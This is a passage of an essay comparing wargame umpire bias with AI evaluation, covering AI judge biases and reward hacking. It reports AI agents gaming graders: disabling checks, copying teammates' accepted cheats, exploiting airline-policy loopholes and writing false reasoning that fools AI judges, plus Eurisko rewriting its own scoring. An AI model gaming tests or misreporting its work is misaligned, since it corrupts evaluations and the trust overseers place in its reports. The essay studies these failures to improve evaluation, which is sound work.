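The lack of data affects some rulings much more than others. At the Naval War College's 2022 forum, reported by Burns and colleagues, Pete Pellegrino doubted that anyone could tell him how to repel 20 bombers from the sea. Craig Koerner described another of the college's programmes, Halsey Alfa, in which students repeatedly play out a naval war in the Pacific. Its umpires assess every shot with tables based on exercises, weapons tests and intelligence, and both teams can consult most of them. Koerner said the results of strikes are relatively easy to assess. But nobody knows how to model an overloaded headquarters that overlooks a vulnerable unit. An umpire's freedom may therefore range from slight to almost complete, depending on the ruling.

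Umpires' control over information is easier to demonstrate. In Global 14B, a large game at the college, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move, and the adjudicators turned these into 214 items of feedback. When the college plays two moves a day, adjudicators have about two hours for each, and sorting the orders can take a third of that, leaving about 80 minutes. At Global 14B's volume, a single team working through the orders one by one would have about seven seconds for each (80 × 60 ÷ 683). Many adjudicators share the work, but they still have to decide what to combine and what to leave out.

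This gives umpires a lot of power, though they may not be dominant. Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, also believes that people cannot predict their own decisions, but he concludes that players' choices are the largest source of error in a wargame, so more accurate combat models would do little to improve the resulting story. If he is right, a biased ruling on a missile strike may matter less than Downes-Martin fears. His argument is less reassuring about an umpire who withholds information, because that changes the players' choices too.

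Neither of them measured how much the choice of umpire affects the outcome. An organiser could measure this by giving several teams of umpires the same orders. Epstein ran a similar experiment with AI judges, and replacing one judge with another changed only slightly more outcomes than run-to-run noise would explain. But those judges had no career or war plan to protect, so the result gives little reassurance about human umpires who do.

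The claim that umpires know no more than players also needs qualifying, because umpires usually see both sides' orders. They therefore know more about the game, though not necessarily about the world it represents. Downes-Martin asks why, if the umpires do have better experts, those experts aren't the players. One answer is that the sponsor may want to see how serving commanders make decisions, which a game played by scholars wouldn't show.

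Downes-Martin goes too far when he distrusts all decisions made in games because decisions are hard to predict. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of American wargames from the Cold War. The players, who included senior officials, were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when the umpires explicitly asked whether they would. Their reluctance at least fits the fact that no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, although Pauly warns against treating game results as predictions.

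One of Pauly's exceptions supports Downes-Martin's main point. A team playing the Soviet Union had drafted a pre-emptive nuclear strike as a contingency but never got the chance to order it. The game still recorded a strike. Someone at the forum suggested that the umpires should have asked the team first, since drafting such an order is much easier than giving it.

The claims about overconfidence and fraud are the weakest. Downes-Martin relies partly on a 1999 study by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, in which people who scored in the lowest quarter on a test tended to rate themselves above average. Later researchers have argued that much of this pattern is a statistical effect. The study also concerns people who are less skilled than others, whereas on a truly new problem everybody may be equally unskilled. The three conditions linked to fraud may be just as common in honest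 research, so finding them in a wargame does not show how likely cheating is.

His conclusion doesn't depend on either claim. If umpires decide which outcomes are possible, which one happens and what each side is told, their beliefs affect the game even if the umpires are modest and honest.

An AI game master has the same kind of power. It might decide that Lena Fischer's evening flight is full, then fail to tell the agent when a seat becomes free. A developer who studied only the agent's choices would blame the agent for not booking the seat. A grader that reads the finished run cannot influence the agent in this way, but it can still be biased.

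### Rulings without recorded assumptions

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) catalogues the ways professional wargames fail. One is undocumented "hand waving", in which the people running the game allow an event without checking whether it could happen. Because the decision isn't recorded, readers of the report can't tell whether the umpire permitted something impossible or forbade something realistic.

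An essay by Robert Rubel, printed as an appendix, gives the example of a Marine brigade meeting its stored equipment at sea. An umpire might skip the detailed calculations and assume that the marines can do this, although nobody has shown that they can. Rubel accepts such shortcuts when a game is about future equipment, provided the umpires record their assumptions. Without that record, a senior officer may base a decision on a result that depended entirely on the marines getting their equipment.

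Umpires can also distort a game by skipping ahead. Players' time is expensive, so most military games have to finish on a fixed day. If the fighting is taking too long, the director may jump forward a week to reach the phase the sponsor wants to study. The umpires then have to assume what both sides did during that week, including decisions the players never made. Rubel says the game becomes partly a story told by the umpires, and that this rarely, if ever, appears in reports.

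Sometimes the problem is overwork. In a large game that Rubel describes, Blue's commanders relied on a shared electronic map. Nobody had told the players that some symbols on it stood for several enemy units. When Blue destroyed some of these units, text messages reported the losses, but the umpires had fallen behind and the map did not change. The commanders noticed the mismatch and stopped trusting the map altogether. An analyst who didn't know why might have concluded that commanders distrust shared maps in general.

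In a later article, *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) describes games in which the organisers decide what situation should exist at the end of a move, then work backwards to what must have happened to produce it. He thinks such games can still reveal flaws in a plan, but cannot show who would win.

He illustrates the danger with an invented case of two games in which umpires sink several ships of the same new type. In one game, the umpires carefully assess the ships' defences. In the other, they sink the ships to see how headquarters handles reports of losses. An analyst who added up the losses would think both games had found the same weakness, when only one had tested for it.

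The organisers' choices can become a game's main finding, as happened in the Naval War College's Global war game in 2000. The scenario put Blue on the brink of war, where it had to act quickly to avoid terrible losses. A small group working for the organisers played the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, this group made quick, aggressive decisions, which allowed Blue's commanders to strike first and win easily. The college's report praised the speed that computer networks gave to command. Rubel, who observed the game, thought the leadership's behaviour was too unrealistic for the result to support this conclusion.

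Pressure on whoever runs a game often comes from above. *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) identifies the game director's superiors, senior players and the sponsor as sources of this pressure. In one major game Downes-Martin observed, one of the director's superiors and a member of the sponsor's staff forced changes partway through, over the director's objections. Analysts could no longer compare information from before and after the changes, and the sponsor lost some of the findings the game was meant to produce. In another game, a retired three-star officer redesigned the play while leading a team, which damaged the results for the four-star officer who had sponsored the game.

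These examples are one man's recollections, and he does not name the games. He was also a career wargame specialist, so he may be quick to see a senior officer's suggestion as interference. But his argument does not depend on anyone having bad intentions. People who once knew how to run games may have forgotten the details, and a change that looks harmless can make the before-and-after comparison impossible.

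### Experts against experts

Organisers often respond to an umpire's limited knowledge by adding experts, but experts can disagree with each other as well as with the rules. Pellegrino calls this "SME-on-SME violence" (SME means subject matter expert). At his college, adjudicators debate the players' orders in a separate room and send back a report of what happened. Experienced players then pick the report apart because it doesn't match what they expected. Each group thinks the other doesn't understand the subject, and some players decide the game is a waste of time.

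Pellegrino also points out that an expert's judgement is still a set of rules, though unwritten. One officer may have learned from a career in submarines that surface ships are easy to find, while another has spent years successfully hiding them. Both apply their rules honestly, but players who see only the ruling cannot tell whose experience it came from.

Sepinsky is more hopeful. He argues that experts who debate in the open will share what they know and eventually compromise on a plausible outcome, which people should trust more if the group is larger and knows more about the subject. He recommends such debates for small games about new ideas, where no model exists and everyone can hear the reasoning. He acknowledges that Pellegrino's account of feuding experts might cast doubt on his argument.

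A compromise is limited by the variety of views that go into it. Rubel describes a military organisation that tried to combine the lessons of many wargames by giving more weight to findings that came up often. Its system mostly recorded what senior experts said, and organisers tended to invite the same experts each time, so an expert could repeat a favourite theory at five games and have it counted as five findings. Agreement in one room can mislead in the same way if everyone there had the same training.

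Open debate at least lets others notice this. In Pellegrino's large games, players and adjudicators may never meet, partly because there isn't time and partly because some information is secret. Keeping them apart keeps hidden forces secret, but it also prevents the people most likely to spot a bad assumption from questioning the person who made it.

### The carriers that sank before Midway

The most famous accusation of umpire bias concerns a wargame in May 1942, in which the staff of the Combined Fleet tested Japan's plan to capture Midway, a small American-held atoll in the Pacific. The usual account comes from *Midway* (1955) by Mitsuo Fuchida, who had led the air attack on Pearl Harbor, and Masatake Okumiya, one of the umpires.

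In their account, American bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers during the game. Okumiya rolled the dice and ruled that the bombers had scored nine hits, sinking the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was presiding, reduced the nine hits to three. *Kaga* still sank, but *Akagi* was only slightly damaged. *Kaga* then reappeared in the next part of the game, which covered operations in the South Pacific. A month later, American dive-bombers destroyed both ships in the real battle, along with the other two carriers in the force.

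Many writers see Ugaki's ruling as a sign of "victory disease", the overconfidence that followed Japan's early successes. Rubel disagrees and calls the umpires "perfectly justified". The imaginary attackers had bombed from level flight, which had generally been ineffective against ships, so the dice roll was a very unlikely result. In the real battle, level bombers from Midway did not hit a single carrier.

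Rubel compares this with a board game his students played. A small Red force needed a one or a two on a ten-sided die to score a hit, and it scored five hits in a row, wrecking a larger Blue fleet. The chance of five straight hits was 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. One Blue player complained, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" A computer can run the same battle a thousand times and show that such a result is rare. Most wargames happen only once, so a single lucky streak can determine everything that follows.

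This is a good defence of changing one ruling, but it leaves out who changed it and when. Ugaki was chief of staff of the fleet whose plan the game was testing. To be impartial, he would have needed to be just as willing to cancel lucky Japanese hits. Suppose two sides are equally likely to win a battle, and the umpire replays it once whenever his own side loses. His side will win 75 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), even if he had a sensible reason for every replay.

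The source is also open to some doubt. In *Shattered Sword* (2005), Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully used Japanese records to refute an important claim Fuchida made about the real battle, that the Japanese carriers were about to launch a massive strike when the American dive-bombers arrived. This does not disprove the story of the wargame, which Okumiya witnessed himself. But Fuchida and Okumiya's book first appeared in Japanese in 1951, nine years after the disaster, and readers should be careful about the motives the two men attribute to Ugaki.

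Rubel thinks the real failure came at another point in the game. Someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during the attack on Midway, and the staff seem to have ignored the question. Their plan depended on surprise, and they had no time to write another. They did not even add more search flights to the north-east, where the American carriers were waiting.

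The people in charge seem to have done more harm by leaving a possibility out of the game than by reducing the number of hits. Even if Okumiya's nine hits had stood, the staff would have learned to fear bombers from Midway, which turned out to be the lesser danger.

### The refloated fleet of 2002

Sixty years later, an American exercise called Millennium Challenge led to a similar accusation. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it in July and August 2002 to test new ways of fighting. It cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with more than 13,000 real personnel. Weuve and colleagues cite Rubel, who described it as a large field exercise with some elements of a wargame.

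Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded Red, an invented enemy in the Persian Gulf. After Blue sent him an ultimatum, he expected an attack and struck first. He sent messages by motorcycle courier because Blue could intercept electronic ones. He then launched a mass of missiles at once and attacked with small boats. The simulation counted at least 16 American ships as sunk, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers restored the ships and continued.

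Van Riper objected mainly to what the organisers did next. They told Red to switch on air-defence radars where Blue could find and destroy them, and did not let it fire on some of the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper learned that his staff were receiving instructions that contradicted his, and he stopped commanding Red partway through the exercise. He said that an exercise advertised as a free contest had become scripted, and he worried that the armed forces would adopt ideas that had never been fairly tested.

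The organisers replied that they had to run an experiment as well as a contest. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that leaving Blue dead after the first day would have wasted almost two weeks of possible learning. The command had also scheduled real parachute and amphibious landings, and the troops and aircraft were available only on certain days. General William Kernan, the exercise's commander, felt he had little choice but to carry out the landings, according to Micah Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015). Other officers denied that anyone had rigged the result and said Red had been free to act within the limits of the exercise.

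The two sides were partly answering different questions. Restoring the fleet was reasonable if the aim was to practise a landing, and the organisers could still have reported that Red won the opening battle. Restricting Red and then presenting Blue's later success as evidence that the new methods work is much harder to justify. According to Zenko, the command acknowledged in its own report that the restrictions on Red had eventually led to a scripted ending and ensured Blue's victory. That supports Van Riper's central complaint, even though there were real practical reasons for the restrictions.

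Restrictions can also affect the decisions that players are still free to make. Rubel warns that when organisers forbid Red to take reasonable actions, its players may become cynical and stop trying. Blue's later successes then show even less about its methods, because Red is no longer playing as well as it could.

An agent evaluation can have the same problem. Suppose the simulated Lena Fischer becomes angry and ends the conversation, so the developer restores the session and tells her to be patient. The agent then rebooks her flight. The second attempt may usefully test the booking tools, but the developer should not count it as evidence that the agent can handle angry customers.

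### Bias written into the rules

Fixed rules would have kept Ugaki from changing the number of hits, but the author of a rule has opinions too. Rubel's essay describes a wargame for college students whose umpires used the Rand Strategic Assessment System, a large computer model of war. Blue's air commanders kept complaining about their results. After a long search, the staff found that the program made Blue's tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effective at night. Someone had written that rule before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles were in use, and nobody had changed it when updating other parts of the program.

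If the correct figure had been 75 per cent, a commander who sent 100 aircraft at night would have got the results of 25 instead of 75. He might reasonably have decided to fight by day, and the software's error would have created the preference for daytime attacks that an analyst then recorded. Weuve and colleagues make the general point that a model pushes players towards the parts of war it represents well and away from those it represents badly.

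The people running the program did not know about the night-flying rule, which affected every game until the players' complaints exposed it. Those complaints suggest that experts do not always defer to a computer.

An evaluation's author also decides what an agent is trying to achieve and which actions it can take. In a study published in early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models lead rival nuclear powers through simulated crises. The models chose from a fixed ladder of actions that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the 21 games. Payne found that GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when it knew the game would end on a certain turn.

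A 2026 article in War on the Rocks compared Payne's study with another AI wargame that had different results. The models had different goals and menus of moves in the two games, which may explain much of the difference. A model told to win territory by a deadline has a reason to escalate that one told to keep the peace lacks, and a model cannot propose a ceasefire monitored by a neutral country if the menu doesn't include it. The comparison cannot separate these causes because several things changed at once. Isolating the menu's effect would require running the same models with the same goals and changing only the menu.

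Payne applied the same rules to every model, so the results can show how the models differ under those rules. They are weaker evidence of how often AI would escalate in a real crisis, where governments don't choose from a numbered list of actions. The War on the Rocks comparison is a reason to vary the goals and the lists of actions before drawing conclusions about real crises.

Automated graders contain similar choices. The rules in Lù and colleagues' web study underrated some agents much more than others, though nobody intended to favour any of them. A rule applied equally to every agent can still favour some, because they may be much better suited to it for reasons unrelated to the task.

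### What AI judges favour

Researchers can test an AI judge for bias more easily than Ugaki's contemporaries could test him, because they can show it the same work with only one detail changed. Three of the best-studied biases concern the order of the answers, their length and whether the judge wrote one of them.

Researchers test for order bias by showing a judge two answers, then showing them again in reverse order. A consistent judge should prefer the same answer both times. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 15 AI judges across more than 150,000 comparisons. The bias varied by judge and task, and was worst when the two answers were close in quality. Anand saw the same effect in newer judges in 2026.

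Some verdicts would change on a second judging even if the order stayed the same, so researchers also need to check the direction of the changes. Suppose a judge contradicts itself on 22 of 100 pairs. If it chose whichever answer came first on 11 of them and whichever came second on the other 11, noise alone could explain the result. If the split was 18 to 4, the judge probably favours the first position. Evaluators can largely cancel this bias by using both orders and counting a contradiction as a tie, but this doubles the number of judgments and does not apply to a judge that scores one run at a time.

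Length is harder to deal with, because a longer answer may really be better. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Yann Dubois and colleagues asked the same model to answer briefly or at length, and had an AI judge compare its answers with a fixed set. The model won 22.9 per cent of comparisons when asked to be brief and 64.3 per cent when asked to be wordy. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent. The judge is now old, so the exact figures probably do not apply to current judges.

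An agent's final report creates a similar risk. One agent might write two pages about how carefully it rebooked Fischer's flight, while another writes, "You're on the 6 p.m. flight." If both made the same booking with her consent, a judge that reads only the reports may prefer the longer one, while a judge that checks the database has less reason to.

The third bias, self-preference, is the closest to an umpire ruling on his own side's plan. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges' scores with human scores, since a model's own answers might simply be better. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers too generously. They also favoured answers from the same company's other models, so using one of those as the judge may not solve the problem.

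Models' preference for their own answers is partly deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this preference on mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where answers could be checked for correctness. Stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right, but they were also especially likely to prefer their own answers when they were wrong. Having judges reason at length before deciding reduced this bias. Counting how often a model votes for itself is therefore not enough to measure the bias.

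Specific criteria reduce bias less than one might expect. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, José Pombal and colleagues (2026) had AI judges check yes-or-no requirements that a program could also verify. Some judges were up to 50 per cent more likely to wrongly pass a failed requirement when they had written the answer themselves. At the upper end, a judge that wrongly passed 10 of every 100 failed requirements in other models' work would wrongly pass 15 of every 100 in its own.

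On a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the same bias moved models' scores by up to 10 points, enough to change the order of leading models. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. Most of this research uses written answers, so the effect on long agent runs is less certain. A judge may be less able to recognise its own style in a list of clicks and database changes than in an essay. Still, a developer that uses its own model to judge its own agent has a commercial interest in a high score, and the judge may make the same mistakes as the agent.

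## Agents and players that exploit the rules or the judge

A biased judge makes mistakes even when nobody is trying to cause them, but players who understand a game's scoring can also cause mistakes on purpose, like the Prussian officers who used the Kriegsspiel's rules to win. According to *Distant History*, what worked under the rulebook came to matter more than what would work in battle. A 1981 tournament in California is a much better documented example.

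### A fleet of hollow asteroids

Trillion Credit Squadron was a fleet-building contest within the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules about armour, fuel, engines and weapons. The fleets then fought in a knockout tournament. Tactics hardly mattered, so the better design usually won.

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, entered a fleet that he had designed with a program called Eurisko. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, explains that each ship had about 50 features with roughly ten options each. That allows about 10⁵⁰ designs for a single ship, far too many to test one by one. Lenat gave the program 146 concepts from the game and a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko then repeated four steps:

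1. It changed the fleet, for example by adding ships or thickening their armour, and discarded any design that the rules did not allow.
2. It simulated a battle between the new fleet and an earlier one.
3. It compared the winner with the loser and wrote rules of thumb to explain the difference, such as that smaller ships are better.
4. It used those rules of thumb to choose the next changes.

Eurisko ran about 10,000 of these battles, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). Each morning Lenat read the results, deleted rules of thumb he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and the program 40 per cent.

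Eurisko's final fleet had 96 ships, while most opponents had about 20. Seventy-five of the 96 were slow, heavily armoured and armed with small missiles. They were cheap to build because they were hollowed-out asteroids, according to *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog post that lists the whole fleet. A typical opponent's ships each had one enormous gun that could destroy another ship with a single shot. In the first round of a typical battle, the opponent destroyed about 15 of Eurisko's ships and lost about 5 of its own, which left 81 against 15. The count then fell to 70 against 11, and two rounds later to 46 against 1. Much of the money spent on the big guns was wasted, because each could destroy only one cheap ship per round.

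Other parts of the design depended on oddities in the rules:

- A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, and the ship fought on at full strength.
- Most of the ships carried a single laser, which was useless in combat but absorbed damage under the game's unrealistic damage rules.
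- In one practice battle, the losing side's last survivor was a lifeboat so small and agile that nothing could hit it. Eurisko then included a similar ship in its fleet. If the fleet was losing, the other ships could withdraw for repairs while this one held the line, and then start the battle again.

Lenat never had to use the unhittable ship. He explained the plan to his opponent in the final, who did some calculations and surrendered.

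The runner-up had a similar but less extreme fleet, though people sometimes tell this as the story of a fleet that no human would have built. Human players looked for loopholes too. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of changes for the next season, Housman (1982) complains that many players used robot pilots to get around a limit on pilots. One writer in *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that Lenat won the tournament and Eurisko was only his tool. The way Lenat himself divided the credit partly supports this, though he says the program found all the loopholes.

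### New rules, new loopholes

Housman reported that some battles had run for as many as 550 rounds without a result. He proposed limiting missiles, banning repairs and giving every attack on a small fighter some chance of hitting. The organisers did ban repairs, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless. The rules also required each fleet to keep some fuel ships behind the front line. Lenat had used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships during the battle, so the organisers made the swap take longer from 1982.

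*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) reports that the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed. For example, a damaged ship could now lower the whole fleet's agility, so it made sense for that ship to fire on itself and sink.

Lenat told Johnson that the organisers published the final rules only about a week before the 1982 tournament. Many of Eurisko's old designs were now illegal or useless, but the general lessons it had learned still applied, such as choosing values close to the limit but not quite at it. The new fleet consisted mostly of fast ships with no armour, nearly the opposite of the first, and it won again. The organisers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he did not enter.

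Lenat called Eurisko's discoveries "synergistic loopholes rather than genuine naval insights" and said his aim had been to win. He thought any hundred-page model of the real world would have gaps, and the program found them more easily because it had no common sense about what a fleet should look like.

Eurisko also produced a rule of thumb that exploited Lenat's scoring. The program rated each rule of thumb from 0 to 1,000 according to how useful it had been, and one soon reached 999. Lenat found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could change any part of the program, including any safeguard he added, so he finally put a small part of the code where they could not modify it.

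Researchers now call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task as intended.

### How often agents cheat their graders

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched the records of its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman describe the findings in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. They count an agent as cheating when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built the task, in a way that invalidates the result.

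They distinguish two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automated scoring without doing what the task's author wanted. The last column gives the share of runs that succeeded through cheating, which is a minimum because the search may have missed some:

| Test | What the agents did | Kind of cheating | Share of runs |
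|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found answers online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Found later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Turned off checks in the code | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (security flaws) | Crashed the target instead of using the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

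These rates are low and would barely change an average score on the first two tests. They matter more on CVE-Bench, where an agent that passes 30 per cent of its runs and cheats in 4.8 per cent has honestly solved only about 25 per cent.

Cheating can also distort comparisons between models, because some cheat more than others. On Cybench, NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 used an online solution, one in which o3 did, and none for the other models. Four cases are too few to rank the models by honesty, but they show why evaluators should check each model separately.

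Rare cheating is easy to miss. If 0.3 per cent of runs involve cheating, someone who reads 50 runs at random has about a 14 per cent chance of seeing at least one case (1 − 0.997⁵⁰). If 4.8 per cent of runs involve cheating, the chance is about 91 per cent. NIST therefore recommends using AI tools to help people search the records.

Newer models seem to try to cheat more often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes security tests in which all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, used shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 per cent. This is not directly comparable with CAISI's figures, which count only cheating that produced a successful result. The British tasks had clear rules, so the models are less likely to have misunderstood them.

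Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators review the records, close loopholes, state the rules clearly in the task, and agree on what agents may do in each benchmark. Without that agreement, one laboratory may treat a web search as cheating while another treats it as normal research. NIST also notes that agents are harder to test than chatbots because an agent that can run code has many more ways to reach an unintended solution.

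### One agent copies another

Clear rules may not be enough when agents can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments that gave 20,111 agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

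When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When he gave single agents the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and 4 of 68 cheated when he removed it from the team instructions.

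Once agents could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent of them cheated too. The effect varied by model. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites other research in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

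Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it. In another experiment, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, and copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent.

Agents may copy an accepted cheat for at least two reasons. They may infer that the team permits cheating, or they may learn from it how to pass a test they could not pass honestly. The audit result supports both explanations, since withdrawing permission reduced copying but most agents still used the method they had seen.

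Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But when the warning came after the cheat had been recorded as accepted, 82 per cent still cheated. An evaluator who accepts a cheat by mistake may therefore have trouble undoing the damage.

Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, with one agent that always cheated. Three rounds after its first cheat, 30 per cent of the other agents were cheating on the same problem. When honest agents posted warnings, the figure was 12 per cent. On the next problem, every agent in the networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, cheating did carry over when agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those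 that had not.

These rates probably overstate how much agents cheat in ordinary work, because every problem contained a test that an honest agent could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The comparisons between conditions are more useful. They show that a model can behave well when an evaluator tests it alone and badly when it sees a colleague rewarded for cheating.

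### Persuading the judge

Prussian players had fewer rules to exploit once an umpire replaced the rulebook, but some could now exploit the umpire. *Distant History* notes that an umpire might feel obliged to accept the opinion of a player who outranked him. Players also challenged umpires more after the veterans of the wars of the 1860s and 1870s retired, because the new umpires had less authority.

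An agent can mislead an AI judge with a false account of its work. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this on agents that use websites. In one example, a customer wanted a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, starting on 30 March, but the agent clicked on 31 March. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly failed the run. The researchers then rewrote the agent's reasoning to say that it had selected 30 March and that the website had confirmed the date. The judge passed this version, although the click and the screenshots were the same.

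The researchers did this with 800 trajectories and nine AI judges. Rewriting the reasoning to sound more confident, without adding any false claims, typically raised the share of bad runs that passed by 5 to 10 percentage points. Making up progress was more effective and raised the share by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V.

The stronger judges were harder to fool, but not immune. When the rewritten reasoning blamed invented problems with the website, the share of bad runs that Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly passed rose by 7.8 points, or half, which implies a rise from about 16 to 23 per cent. For o4-mini, the share more than doubled, from about 6 to 14 per cent. Judges with similar accuracy on the original runs differed a lot in how easily the rewritten ones fooled them, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have identified the vulnerable judges.

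Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress from 27 to 18 points on GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 on o4-mini. Giving the judges a list of key requirements helped some of them, but less consistently. Judges that became harder to fool often also marked more good runs as failures.

The researchers wrote the false reasoning used in the main experiment, so the experiment does not show how often agents deceive judges on their own. They also ran a small test with live agents on 50 tasks, telling one agent to report problems candidly and another to play them down. The two completed about the same number of tasks, but GPT-4o's verdicts overstated the second agent's success rate by 22.9 points. All nine judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But a developer who trains an agent on an AI judge's scores could unintentionally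 reward persuasive writing.

In the run where Lena Fischer's agent rebooked her without asking, the agent might write in its reasoning that she had agreed to the evening flight. A judge that accepts this claim will pass the run, while one that reads her messages will see that she never agreed. The false claim can't affect a program that checks only the final booking, because that program doesn't check for consent at all.

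### Judges that agree and are still fooled

Evaluators often test a rubric by checking whether several judges using it give similar scores, but agreement between judges does not show whether an agent could exploit the rubric. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that asks for helpful, factual and clear answers. A shop's policy allows 30 days for returning electronics, but a fluent answer promises 60. Several judges may all give the answer a high score because none checks the policy, and their agreement makes that score look more reliable.

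Roy and colleagues measured how easily each rubric could lead to such mistakes. One AI model, the attacker, read a criterion and wrote an answer designed to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. An AI judge scored the answer. If the score was high, another model, the verifier, decided whether the answer was a violation, without seeing the score or the attacker's strategy. The fool rate is the share of attempts that received a high score and were confirmed as violations. If the judge gives high scores to 60 of 100 attempts and the verifier confirms 46 of those as violations, the fool rate is 46 per cent.

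They compared criteria produced by six methods. One method's criteria gave the highest agreement between judges, while another's were the hardest to exploit, with a fool rate of 30 per cent. They then repaired their own criteria, for example by adding clauses about what a judge should not reward, and this cut the fool rate from 46.4 to 36.0 per cent. An evaluator who measured only agreement would have missed the improvement, because agreement barely changed, going from 0.531 to 0.519 (where 1 is perfect agreement).

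More than a third of the attacks still succeeded after the repair. The attacker could read the criteria, which an agent in a real evaluation may not be able to do. The verifier was an AI model that could make mistakes, and the tests used chat answers rather than long agent runs. The fool rate is therefore better for comparing rubrics than for predicting how often agents will exploit them.

Epstein also notes that rubrics that evaluators have tuned for agreement can miss behaviour that no criterion mentions. The same rubric can let a deceptive shortcut through and penalise an agent for honestly refusing to do something it should not do.

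### The airline passenger's upgrade

Claude Opus 4.5's airline loophole is a harder case, because sensible people can disagree about whether the agent did anything wrong. The details are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model. The simulated airline did not allow changes to basic economy flights, and the benchmark expected the agent to refuse when a customer asked for one. Claude found two ways to help without breaking the wording of the policy:

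- It cancelled the booking and made a new one, on the grounds that this was not a change.
- It upgraded the passenger to a higher cabin class, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flight, which the policy allowed in that class. It could then move the passenger back to the cheaper class.

Some customers were in distress. When one needed to reschedule a trip after a death in the family, Claude's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking".

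The grader marked these runs as failures. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1 per cent on the airline tasks, and 87.8 per cent after Anthropic corrected the loopholes and several other faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose only from 70.0 to 77.4 per cent, so the corrections widened Opus's lead from 0.1 to 10.4 points. Anthropic was correcting a test of its own models, and it does not say how much of the rise came from fixing the loopholes. It sent the corrections to the benchmark's developers and advised against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

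These runs could count as successes because the passenger got the flight she needed and the agent followed the policy as written. In the second method, she also paid for the upgrade. One objection is that the airline clearly meant to prevent such changes. If every agent made them, the restriction would have little effect, and the airline might have to raise its cheapest fares. Anthropic describes the behaviour as real helpfulness, but also as a gap between following the letter of an instruction and its spirit.

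Anthropic then rewrote the policy to say that it was meant to prevent any way of changing the flight, and Claude stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that Claude would follow the airline's intent once it was stated. By contrast, most of Vaid's agents copied the cheat when they saw it accepted, even though their instructions already forbade it.

### Exploit or legitimate surprise

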